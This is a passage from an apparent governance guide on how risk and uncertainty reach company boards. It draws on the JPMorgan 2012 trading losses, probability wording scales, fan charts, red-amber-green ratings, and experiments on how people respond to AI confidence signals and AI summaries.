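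The task force thought this had probably lowered the VaR but could not determine by how much. It also found that the bank's Model Review Group, which was supposed to check models independently, had required only limited back-testing. The group approved the model even though it knew about the manual spreadsheets. There was some evidence that the group had hurried under pressure from the office.

The bank had other warnings besides VaR. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. In January, Iksil told his supervisor that the size of the positions was becoming "scary". Around the start of March, another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. The office's senior risk officer thought the estimate was garbage, but it turned out to be very close to the actual loss.

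In early April, newspapers reported on the trades, and a week later Dimon dismissed the story as "a complete tempest in a teapot". On 10 May, the bank announced losses of about $2 billion and went back to the old VaR model, which raised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. In July, the bank cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million because it no longer trusted the values the traders had given their positions.

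In September 2013, JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to American and British regulators. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that senior managers knew in the spring of 2012 about problems with the valuations but did not properly inform the board's audit committee before the bank published its quarterly figures.

The losses came from the traders' very large bets, not from the VaR model, and several other measures showed the danger. But the new model removed a limit breach that would otherwise have needed an explanation. The temporary rise in the bank's limit also shows that thresholds do little if managers can move them once the business has broken them.

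### Independent review and direct access to the board

Independent review can fail, as it did at JPMorgan, which already had several of the safeguards a company might adopt in response to such a case. SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months when the new model arrived, and the review group was separate from the traders.

The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 offers a plausible explanation in its description of "effective challenge", which requires reviewers with relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get things changed. JPMorgan's reviewers could see that the spreadsheets were a problem but let the office use the model before the spreadsheets were fixed. The insurer's risk officer should be able to hold a paper back from the board until someone answers a material doubt, or attach the doubt to the paper without the sponsor's consent.

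The risk officer should also have direct access to the chair of the board's risk committee, without the chief executive's permission. This removes several points at which a caveat can get lost, and a sponsor who knows about the arrangement has less reason to try to hide something. Case histories cannot show how often direct access works, because a warning that reaches the board in time rarely leads to a public inquiry.

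Whether a doubt reaches the board also depends on the officer recognising that it matters. The JPMorgan officer who dismissed the $6.3 billion estimate would hardly have taken it to a director. Some events should therefore go to the risk committee automatically, such as raising a limit that the business has just broken, or replacing a model in a way that sharply reduces the reported risk. These events are rare and easy to recognise, and nobody has to judge whether the new limit or risk figure is right before reporting them.

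The obvious objection to escalating more doubts is that they will overwhelm the directors. JPMorgan's 330 breaches came to nearly three a day, and a board that received them all would soon have stopped reading. Flagging many doubts also protects the people who flag them, as Justice Lee suspected of the oversized board packs in *ASIC v Bekier*. Reviewers have the same incentive as authors, because people may blame a reviewer for missing an error but seldom for giving an unnecessary warning.

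This is a good argument against sending every flag to the board, but a weak one against independent review. JPMorgan's directors needed to hear that the office had broken its limit and that a new model was about to halve the reported risk without any reduction in the trades. They did not need 330 notices. Somebody had to pick out those two facts for them, and it was not safe to leave that to the people whose trades were in question.

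The insurer can keep the doubts that don't reach the board in a log that directors can open. Once or twice a year, the risk committee could review a random sample from the log. If it would have wanted to hear about 3 out of 20, the thresholds are probably too high or the risk officer is applying them badly. If none of the doubts escalated in a year led to a changed decision, a new condition or further enquiry, the thresholds may be too low, or the directors may not be reading the warnings.

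## Should uncertainty be put in words, numbers or charts?

In March 1951, American intelligence officials warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent thought the odds were about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman and his staff had thought the phrase meant much lower odds.

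Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had agreed the wording, what probability they had meant. As he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had approved the sentence without realising that they disagreed. The insurer's directors could likewise all accept the sentence "The claims system will probably be ready on time" while each assuming a different probability.

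Before the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's senior military officers, described its chance of success as "fair". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes a history according to which General David Gray, who had worked on that assessment, still regretted in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures. He thought the misreading of "fair" was one of the project's key misunderstandings.

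For most estimates in a board paper, a number next to a plain word works better than the word alone. The number also needs a sentence about the evidence behind it, because a precise number can be based on weak evidence.

### How likely is "likely"?

Kent's remedy was a chart that tied five phrases to odds. "Probable", for example, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought this gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up trying to make the chart official. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement on other terms.

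Official scales now exist, but they conflict. American intelligence analysts follow a directive known as ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies.) The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses the scale in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010). "Likely" means 55% to 80% in the first and 66% to 100% in the second, so the same probability can get a different word:

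| Probability | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Likely | About as likely as not |
| 75% | Likely | Likely |
| 85% | Very likely | Likely |
| 97% | Almost certain | Very likely |

Even within one scale, a word can be too broad for the decision. An American intelligence analyst would call both a 55% chance and an 80% chance "likely". Suppose the coastal launch gains the insurer £10 million if the claims system is ready on time and loses £20 million if it isn't. If p is the chance that the system is ready on time, the expected gain in millions of pounds is 10p − 20(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above two-thirds. The insurer should expect to lose £3.5 million at 55% and to gain £4 million at 80%.

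Publishing a scale also doesn't ensure that readers follow it. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested IPCC sentences on 25 samples of readers across 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University, most readers took "very likely" to mean around 70%, although the IPCC defines it as at least 90%. When the sentences included numbers as well as words, readers were twice as likely to interpret the most extreme terms correctly. The results matched the team's earlier work in the United States.

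Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma that such cautious readings would lead people to underestimate some of the dangers. A director who reads "very likely to exceed our risk limit" as 70% would underestimate the risk in the same way. The participants were members of the public, and directors may be more used to probabilities. But Kent's colleagues were professionals, and they misunderstood a sentence they had worked on.

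A company that prefers words could start by asking its directors what each word means to them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from this kind of evidence. Readers understood these scales better than those used by the IPCC and by American and British intelligence. Writing "70%" is simpler, though, and Mastrandrea and colleagues also preferred a numerical range without verbal terms when there is enough information.

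The word "unlikely" needs particular care. Kent used it for a chance of about one in four, and he warned that a reader might take it as a dismissal. For example, a board told that a missed launch date is "unlikely" might dismiss a one-in-four risk that it should consider.

### A separate grade for the evidence

A probability of 70% may be based on ten past projects or a thousand, so both official scales include a separate grade for the evidence. IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into a confidence level, from "very low" to "very high". They should normally state a likelihood only when their confidence is high, so an informed reader can take an IPCC "likely" as a sign of good evidence.

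American intelligence analysts base their confidence levels on their sources, their logic and their understanding of the subject. ODNI's rules forbid them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two. If a board reads "We have high confidence that the system will probably be ready", one director may think the chance is 70% and the evidence is good, while another may think "high confidence" means a 90% chance.

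The IPCC's earlier usage encouraged this second reading. In *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment*, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. Under the 2010 guidance, readers should not interpret confidence as a probability. *Confident, likely, or both?* reports that critics still complain about inconsistent use and unclear distinctions between the terms. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* argues that a phrase such as "medium confidence" at the end of a general statement may add little more than "we think that".

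American officials have had similar trouble. A National Intelligence University paper (2024), written in 2019, describes how senior readers' frustration led to a 2013 instruction to separate the two grades. ODNI adopted the separation in 2015, but the confusion continued. Agencies disagreed on what the levels meant, and analysts seemed to default to "moderate". The paper also points out that the same facts affect both grades. Poor sources should usually make an analyst less certain of the outcome as well as less confident in the estimate.

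*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) proposes describing how much an estimate might change in response to new information. This is more useful than "moderate confidence" because directors can use it to work out the value of waiting for that information. Suppose the claims system has a 70% chance of being ready on time, and a test next month is equally likely to raise that to 90% or lower it to 50%. Launching now has an expected gain of £1 million. If the insurer waits, it can launch after a good result, with an expected gain of £7 million, and cancel after a bad one. Waiting is therefore worth £3.5 million on average, before the cost of the delay.

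### Do ranges reduce trust?

Executives may leave out a range because they fear looking incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether readers lose trust when they are told a number is uncertain. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

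| What readers saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on trust in the number or in the writers. The verbal caveat reduced trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, and trust in the writers by 0.28. In the second experiment, the caveat again reduced trust in the number, but it did not reduce trust in the source. Numerical uncertainty had only a minor effect on trust across four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field test with 1,531 people on the BBC News website.

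The caveat was vaguer than the range, so the comparison partly tested the effect of vagueness. An executive who writes "there is some uncertainty around this figure" may lose more trust than one who gives the range, and also tells the board less.

In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range made no significant difference to how uncertain readers thought the number was. They may have had no way to tell whether 142,000 people was a wide range for unemployment. The insurer's directors could have the same problem with a claims forecast of £32 million to £53 million. The forecast would mean much more to them if the board paper added that the plan loses money above £47 million.

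Other studies have had less reassuring results. A review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes research in which 25–49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A later paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, calls the evidence mixed. It cites a COVID-19 study in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing a range for future deaths instead of a single number. That study may be closer to a board's situation, because most board papers are about the future, while van der Bles and colleagues tested facts about the past and present.

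Directors should trust a poor forecast less, so a warning that lowers their trust in it has worked.

### Do numbers change decisions?

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with 407 national security professionals, whose jobs are closer to a director's, and 3,017 people recruited online. Participants who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky proposals and more open to gathering information. Critics of numerical probabilities had predicted the opposite, arguing that numbers create an illusion of rigour, so decision-makers would approve risky actions too readily and see less need for further information.

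One possible explanation is that readers can take "a good chance of success" to mean whatever probability they like, but when they see "70%" they also think of the 30% chance of failure. This gives a proposal's sponsor a reason to prefer words.

When the participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident than using words, especially those who were worst at the task. A head of pricing who has always written "probably" may therefore write 95% when the evidence supports only 75%. Training might reduce this problem. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a study of 1,894 national security officials in which two minutes of training significantly improved performance. Training this short could be included in the template for a board paper.

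Like directors, national security officials make high-stakes decisions from other people's analysis. But a director can question the paper's author, discuss the answer with colleagues and ask for a revised paper. The survey experiments also concerned hypothetical choices. They make it plausible that numbers would lead a board to ask for more information, but they don't show that numbers would improve its decisions.

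### The argument about quantification

If management gives percentages, the board can check their calibration against what happened, which it can't do with forecasts of "a good chance". Numbers can also carry more information. In a study of 888,328 geopolitical forecasts, Friedman, Baker and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to match common verbal categories made the forecasts less accurate.

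In the 1970s, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) wanted to know why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did, as Marchio recounts in *If the Weatherman Can*. The agency tried percentages in 1976 and then dropped them. By 2015, it had told its analysts in an internal note not to use percentages for likelihood.

Opponents of numbers worry that a percentage implies evidence that doesn't exist. Supporters reply that any belief about an uncertain event can have a probability, however subjective. That is true, but 50% based on good records looks the same as 50% based on complete ignorance. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Kent wanted to reserve "possible", on its own, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Readers would then know to prepare for those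 events, provided that writers did not also use the word for trivial ones.

Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to be only as precise as the evidence allows, and management can do the same. If the insurer knows only that climate change will raise storm claims, it should say so and explain why. If it can defend a range but not a probability for that range, it should give the range and the assumptions behind it. It should give a percentage only when past cases or a considered expert judgement support one.

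*Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper objection, that some professional uncertainty isn't about missing information. A doctor may notice a pattern of visits that could indicate domestic abuse. Software can estimate the probability of various illnesses, but the doctor must still decide how to record the suspicion without putting the patient at risk. The same situation can support several reasonable interpretations, and people may disagree about the values involved. Delacroix and colleagues fear that a focus on percentages will weaken the judgement professionals need in such cases.

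The insurer could face a similar question about its claims-sorting system. Suppose the system estimates a 70% chance that a claim is fraudulent because the customer's account keeps changing. The company can't tell from that number how to treat somebody whose house has just flooded. But it can count some of what matters, such as how many honest customers the system would wrongly accuse each year. The company should give that figure in the paper and then ask the directors, in words, whether they find it acceptable.

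Delacroix and colleagues argue that percentages weaken professional judgement, but they do not test this. A sponsor can also use "this can't be quantified" as an excuse for not having tried. A good test is to ask what evidence would change the sponsor's mind. If any would, at least part of the uncertainty is probably about facts.

Kent also saw the opposite pressure, with officials sometimes demanding estimates of things his analysts had no way of knowing and threatening to ask someone less expert if they refused. Once, the analysts produced the tables but printed a warning across them in red, in case somebody separated the numbers from the text. An illustrative figure in a board paper likewise needs its warning in the same cell or sentence.

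### Ranges, frequencies and scenarios

A range suits costs, dates and other quantities. It needs a probability, because "£32 million to £53 million" could be meant to contain the result half the time or nine times in ten. Even a 90% range leaves out the worst outcomes. If the insurer could lose £100 million in a disastrous year, the board paper should give that figure separately. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report such extremes because unlikely events can have very large consequences.

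A frequency expresses a probability as a count, such as "7 of the last 10 comparable projects were on time". It shows how much evidence there is and lets a director ask whether the projects were comparable. Frequencies also make some calculations easier. In 1995, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported that people solved 46% of probability problems when the information was given as counts, compared with 16% when it was given as standard probabilities. Counts also help in reporting automatic checks on a draft, since "16 of the 52 flagged claims were wrong" is easier to follow than separate detection and false-alarm rates.

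Some frequencies mislead, however. A "one-in-twenty-year storm" sounds remote, but if the yearly chance is 5% and the years are independent, there is a 40% chance of at least one during a ten-year plan. The board paper should give the chance over the period the board is committing the company to.

Framing also matters. People react more negatively to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, although the two mean the same thing. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest stating both probabilities. "A 70% chance of being on time and a 30% chance of being late" is only a few words longer than either half alone, and it makes it harder for a sponsor to mention only the favorable half.

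A scenario describes how several things could go wrong together. For example, a stormy year with a shortage of builders would turn the insurer's £6 million profit into a £2.8 million loss. Unlike a range, a scenario shows directors the cause of the loss, so they can discuss what they would do about it.

Scenarios often have no probabilities attached. If management presents a good, a middling and a bad scenario, directors may treat the middle one as the forecast, even if nobody meant it that way. Management also chooses which scenarios to include, so a mild "bad" scenario can make a risky plan look safe. Management should at least say whether to expect the bad scenario once in five years or once in fifty, if anyone can support such an estimate.

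### The Bank of England's fan charts

A fan chart combines many ranges in one picture. Its shaded bands widen from the latest known figure because the distant future is harder to forecast. The Bank of England began publishing one for inflation in 1996. In later versions, the Bank expected inflation to be within the darkest band 30 times in 100 and within the whole fan 90 times in 100. The chart didn't show how far outside the fan inflation might go the other 10 times.

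In November 2021, the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at about 5% the following April. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices. A 90% range should miss one time in ten, so one bad miss doesn't prove that the range on a fan chart was too narrow. But it did raise the question of what readers had learned from the chart about the dangers.

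The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In *Forecasting for Monetary Policy Making and Communication at the Bank of England* (2024), he found that its forecasts had become less accurate, but that other central banks had made comparable errors. He recommended abandoning the Bank's fan charts because he thought they had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank could not communicate more directly, and received little public attention. He wanted the Bank to use more alternative scenarios.

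The Bank committed to acting on the review. In November 2024, it described three cases for how quickly inflationary pressures might fade. In May 2025, it published one scenario with weaker demand and another with more persistent inflation.

A fan chart shows how wrong a forecast could be but not what would make it wrong, while a scenario mainly shows the causes. The Bank had good reason to want causes because it had to explain its interest-rate decisions to the public and financial markets. The insurer's board needs to know both the chance that claims will exceed £47 million and which events would push them there. A single 90% range and two scenarios would probably be enough, and would be easier to read than a fan chart. If management still wants a fan chart, it should draw a line across it at £47 million.

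Bernanke's review was based on expert judgement, not an experiment on readers, so it doesn't show that people understand scenarios better. His point about public attention may not apply to directors, because they can ask the author to explain a chart.

### Red, amber and green

Many companies rate the risks in a board paper as red, amber or green. The colours help directors find the worst problems quickly, but each one combines several facts. Amber might mean a moderate chance of a moderate loss, a small chance of a ruinous one, or an untested model.

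Combining likelihood and loss into a single colour rating can reverse the order of two risks. Suppose a company counts a chance of 10% or more as high and a loss of £10 million or more as large. It rates a risk red if both apply and amber if only one does. An 11% chance of losing £11 million is red, with an expected loss of £1.2 million. A 9% chance of losing £100 million is amber, with an expected loss of £9 million. The risk analyst Tony Cox showed in 2008 that grids of this kind can systematically give higher ratings to smaller risks.

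Ratings are also easy to manipulate. A manager who lowers an estimate from 11% to 9% may turn a red risk amber without saying anything obviously false. Project managers sometimes call a project a "watermelon" if it is reported as green but is red underneath. Averaging can also hide serious problems, such as one red that could stop the launch among nine minor greens. A manager who is unsure may choose amber because it is the easiest rating to defend, just as intelligence analysts seemed to default to "moderate".

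The insurer can keep the colours as an index to the paper if each one comes with the probability, the size of the loss and a few words on the evidence. An unassessed risk should have a label such as "not tested" instead of a colour. The ratings should also appear as words, because about one man in twelve has trouble telling red from green.

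## Do people decide better when an AI output comes with its confidence?

In recent experiments, showing people an AI system's confidence changed what they believed or how much they checked, but usually didn't make their own answers more accurate. Suppose the insurer's analyst asks a language model how many houses in the coastal region are suitable, and the board paper says the model was 60% confident in its figure. The directors may trust the figure less and may ask where it came from, but they won't necessarily make a better decision about the expansion.

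### Trust, overreliance and decision quality

Trust is a person's belief that the AI is reliable, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Overreliance is accepting an AI output when it is wrong, so researchers can count it only if they know the right answers. Decision quality is harder to measure for a board, because a sensible decision can turn out badly. Most experiments avoid this problem by using questions with known answers and counting the correct responses.

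A warning can improve one of these outcomes and damage another. Suppose an AI tool answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A director who accepts every answer is right 80 times. If a general warning that "AI can make mistakes" leads the director to reject 20 answers at random, they will reject, on average, 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones. A more selective warning might mark 20 answers, 12 of which are wrong.

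| What the director does | Wrong AI answers accepted | Director's right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 80 |
| Rejects 20 at random after a general warning | 16 | 68 |
| Rejects the 20 that a selective warning marks | 8 | 84 |
| Has staff check those 20 against reliable sources | 8 | 92 |

The general warning reduces trust and overreliance, but the director gets 12 fewer right answers. The selective warning helps a little if the director rejects every answer it marks. It helps much more if somebody checks the marked answers, because 8 of the 20 were right.

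### What readers think a language model knows

People who use a chatbot usually have to judge an answer's reliability from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well they do this. The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to the researchers' university, UC Irvine (2025).

In the experiments, 301 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They did not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities. The table compares how well the participants' estimates and the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones when the models gave their usual explanations. The scores are AUROCs (0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect).

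| Model and type of question | Model's hidden confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models had useful information about their own reliability, but very little of it reached the readers, who generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did not judge the answers significantly better, so directors' general experience may not help them either.

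In a second experiment, the explanations opened by saying that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. They were either long (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5), short (34 words) or limited to the answer and how sure the model was. People believed the "sure" answers most and the "not sure" answers least. They also believed long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text did not help them spot errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest version.

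This length effect is a particular problem for AI-drafted papers because a model can easily produce another page of reasons. If the insurer's analyst asks it to "expand the justification" for the house count, directors may become more confident in a figure that nobody has checked.

Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. Participants had seen the three wordings regardless of how confident the model was, so the researchers kept only the responses where wording and confidence happened to match, rather than running a live test. In that subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better than people who had read the usual explanations.

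Participants could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it with a better one, so their own answers did not become more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, they had to answer each question after reading the model's response, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

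In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy similarly found that a predictive model's confidence scores helped people adjust their trust in it, but that this was not enough to improve their decisions. Better decisions may also depend on whether people have information that the AI lacks.

Unlike these participants, directors don't have to supply a better answer themselves. If they doubt the house count, they can send it back to management or postpone the decision. A confidence signal could therefore help a board more than it helped the participants, if it leads someone to check the output.

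### Does a more detailed signal make people check more?

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, had more encouraging results. The researchers asked 404 people to answer medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

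A phrase like this covers the whole answer, even if only one fact in it is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detail would help. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini, and half of those answers were wrong. None of the participants worked in medicine, but they could open the links in the AI's answer or search the web before answering yes or no.

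All four groups saw the same answers. The first group saw no uncertainty information. The second saw a bar with one percentage for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and arguments for or against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw the text with its more uncertain words shaded red.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Right final answers | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
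|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% | 4.25 |
| One score | 77% | 55% | 62% | 4.09 |
| A score per argument | 82% | 52% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed the share of right final answers. The shaded words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, though a warning should lower it. The rise did not differ significantly between the AI's right and wrong answers, so there is no good evidence that the shading helped people tell them apart.

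People who saw the diagram, by contrast, opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants used the diagram as a substitute for outside checking. The single score reduced people's confidence in their own answers but did not significantly change their agreement with the AI or how much they checked.

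The experiment can't show that detail alone caused these differences, because each display also used its own type of chart, and the shading came from token probabilities while the percentages came from the model's stated confidence. The scores were also uncalibrated, and better-calibrated scores might have helped more. The questions were hard enough that checking often failed. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right.

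Even so, the result is a reason to be careful about printing a score beside every sentence of a board paper, because a director may take the scores as evidence that someone has already checked the claims. If the analyst has traced the house count to a land registry, the paper should cite the registry and leave out the model's score.

### Forecast ranges on a hospital ward

The medical questions had definite answers, but much of a board paper consists of forecasts. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts with people who might use them at work in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*. Their 16 participants worked at a hospital. Twelve were ward managers or assistant managers who planned shifts, and four were nurses.

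The participants used a prototype that predicted how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. One version showed each forecast as a line. Another added a shaded 95% range and a button that explained how to read it. A third also let them compare the previous month's forecasts with what had happened. With each version, participants had to find the days that needed a staffing change and the days with the highest or lowest forecasts. With the second and third versions, they also had to say when the forecasts were most or least uncertain.

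Many participants misread the range despite the explanatory note. When asked for the most uncertain day, they often chose the day when the shaded area was highest instead of the day when it was widest. Each question was scored from 0 to 1, with credit for right days and a penalty for wrong ones. When participants had to find the least uncertain days for care demand, the average score was only 0.38 with the range and 0.28 with the range and past forecasts.

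The range also lowered people's average confidence in their decisions, from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. But their scores on a trust questionnaire did not change significantly, and neither did their ability to find the days that needed action (0.96 without the range and 0.94 with it). Confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the tasks.

The range may still be useful. The prototype highlighted the days that needed action, so participants could do very well on that question without thinking about uncertainty. Rollwagen and colleagues also drew the ranges by hand to suit the tasks, and 16 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. They cite a study of skin-cancer screening in which people adjusted their reliance on the AI better when it gave its uncertainty as a frequency.

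One participant asked what to do with the uncertainty. Another suggested planning spare staff for days when the absence forecast was especially uncertain. A board paper could likewise state what the company would need if claims reached the top of their range, such as more reinsurance.

In a separate task, the prototype suggested six changes to a shift plan, either with or without short reasons. People accepted about as many suggestions with reasons (4.50) as without (4.44). Eye-tracking glasses showed that people spent a smaller share of their time looking at the shift plan when the suggestions came with reasons. Rollwagen and colleagues think the reasons partly replaced independent checking, much as the diagram seems to have done in the medical experiment.

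### When the confidence figure is wrong

A poorly calibrated confidence figure can be worse than none. In the earlier example, the coastal launch gains £10 million if the claims system is ready on time and loses £20 million if it isn't. Suppose an AI forecasts an 85% chance that the system will be ready, but its past forecasts of 85% came true only 60% of the time. The board would expect to gain £5.5 million, when it should expect to lose £2 million. Without the 85% figure, a director might have asked how similar projects had gone.

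An underconfident figure may lead the board to turn down a good plan, for example when the AI gives a forecast 60% confidence but such forecasts come true 85% of the time.

In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (2024), Jingshu Li and colleagues found that poorly calibrated confidence scores led people to rely on an AI at the wrong times and make worse decisions. Participants had trouble detecting the poor calibration. In a second experiment, telling people how well calibrated the AI was helped them notice the problem, but they then trusted the AI too little, and their decisions did not improve.

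A note saying "this tool tends to be overconfident" isn't a good fix, because it leaves each director to guess how much to subtract from the stated confidence. Management should correct the figure using the tool's record of past forecasts, or leave it out if there is no such record.

Well-calibrated confidence estimates can still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, so using them to remove errors can remove many right answers too. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time. To cut that to 5% by withholding its least certain answers, the model would have to withhold more than half of its right ones. A company that deleted every low-confidence claim from its board papers would lose a lot of true and possibly important information.

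### Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price

Few experiments on AI advice have used senior business people. One exception, which *Harvard Business Review* published in 2025, involved more than 300 managers and executives. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the participants looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price a month later. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to consult ChatGPT alone or to discuss the forecast in small groups without AI, after which everyone made a second forecast.

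The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by about $2.20. The outcome a month later showed that consulting ChatGPT had made forecasts less accurate and talking to colleagues had made them more accurate.

The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence. This is a weak measure, since people may have copied a decimal from the chatbot. A better measure is how often the ranges people give contain the actual result. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) cites a survey from long before chatbots, in which company finance chiefs gave ranges that should have contained the stock market's return 80% of the time. The ranges contained it only 36% of the time, which shows that the executives were badly overconfident. The paper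 found that GPT-4's ranges were much better calibrated. An AI could therefore help executives widen their ranges even if its single forecasts mislead them, but the Nvidia experiment did not test this.

Because the assignment was random, the difference between the groups probably came from how people consulted. But one group used ChatGPT without talking to colleagues, while the other talked to colleagues without using AI. No group reconsidered alone, and none used ChatGPT and then discussed its answer, although a board would normally have both AI and discussion. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the chatbot and how much from the lack of discussion.

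The accuracy result also depends on what happened to one company's shares. People who lowered their forecasts became more accurate, which suggests that the first forecasts were generally too high. If Nvidia's price had risen sharply instead, the ChatGPT users' optimism could have made them the better forecasters. The version of ChatGPT they used had no live market data, which a current tool could look up.

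The executives did not receive a calibrated confidence figure with ChatGPT's advice, so the study doesn't show whether one would have helped. BCG's *How People Create and Destroy Value with Gen AI* describes a 2023 experiment with the same limitation. On a business problem that was too hard for GPT-4, people who used the model performed 23% worse than people who didn't, and many took its misleading answer at face value. Both experiments show that business experience doesn't reliably protect people from bad AI advice.

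### Directors who read an AI summary

A well-written warning can't help directors who read the insurer's paper mainly through a chatbot, if the chatbot's summary leaves it out.

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts to check whether the summaries drew broader conclusions. For example, a summary might change "the treatment was effective in this group of patients" to "the treatment is effective".

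Most of the models overgeneralised. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries written by people. Asking the models to be accurate did not solve the problem.

The same change would be serious in the insurer's paper. A summary could turn "The forecasts missed by 6% on average, but by 30% near the sea" into "the forecasts are accurate to within 6%". A director who looked up the 6% would find it in the paper and might not read the rest of the sentence.

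Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten models on scientific texts, which differ from board papers in length and style. All ten are now old, and nobody appears to have published the same test on the leading models of late 2026, so the exact rates may no longer apply. Current models may still overgeneralise, though, because the newer models in the test tended to do so more than the older ones.

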